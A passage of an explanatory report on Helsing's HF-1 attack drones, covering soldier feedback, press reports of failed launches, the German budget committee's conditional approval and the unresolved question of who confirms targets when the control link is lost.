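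The drones improved, seemingly more because of soldiers' feedback than press coverage. Helsing's staff visit the crew near Pokrovsk, which reports faults to them in a support chat, and the sergeant credits this sort of feedback with turning the HF-1 into a useful weapon. Journalists may have learned of some faults from the same complaints. It is unclear whether publication made Helsing fix anything faster.

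Two days after Bloomberg's report, Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026) reported that the members of parliament responsible for defence spending saw no risk to the German purchase. Five weeks later the budget committee approved the drones, "albeit with conditions", according to *Kamikaze drones for the German Armed Forces* (2026). Requiring the drones to pass qualification first is a sensible response to reports of failed launches. The reports may have encouraged this requirement, though there is no public proof. A first purchase of a new kind of weapon might well have included it anyway.

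By November 2026, attitudes had changed enough for the German army's chief to watch Helsing's drones hit tanks in Lithuania (Mukhina, 2026, *German army chief watches drones from Helsing company that supplies weapons*). Investors also still backed the company. GTAI's *German Defense Start-Up Sets New VC Record* (2026) calls Helsing's July funding round the largest that any German company has ever closed.

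The known conditions of the German contract cover whether the drone works but not who confirms a target, although Enders had raised the problem of the lost link seven months before the vote. A failed launch is easy to demonstrate and embarrassing for a ministry that has paid for the drone, while an attack on a target that nobody confirmed may look like a success in the statistics.
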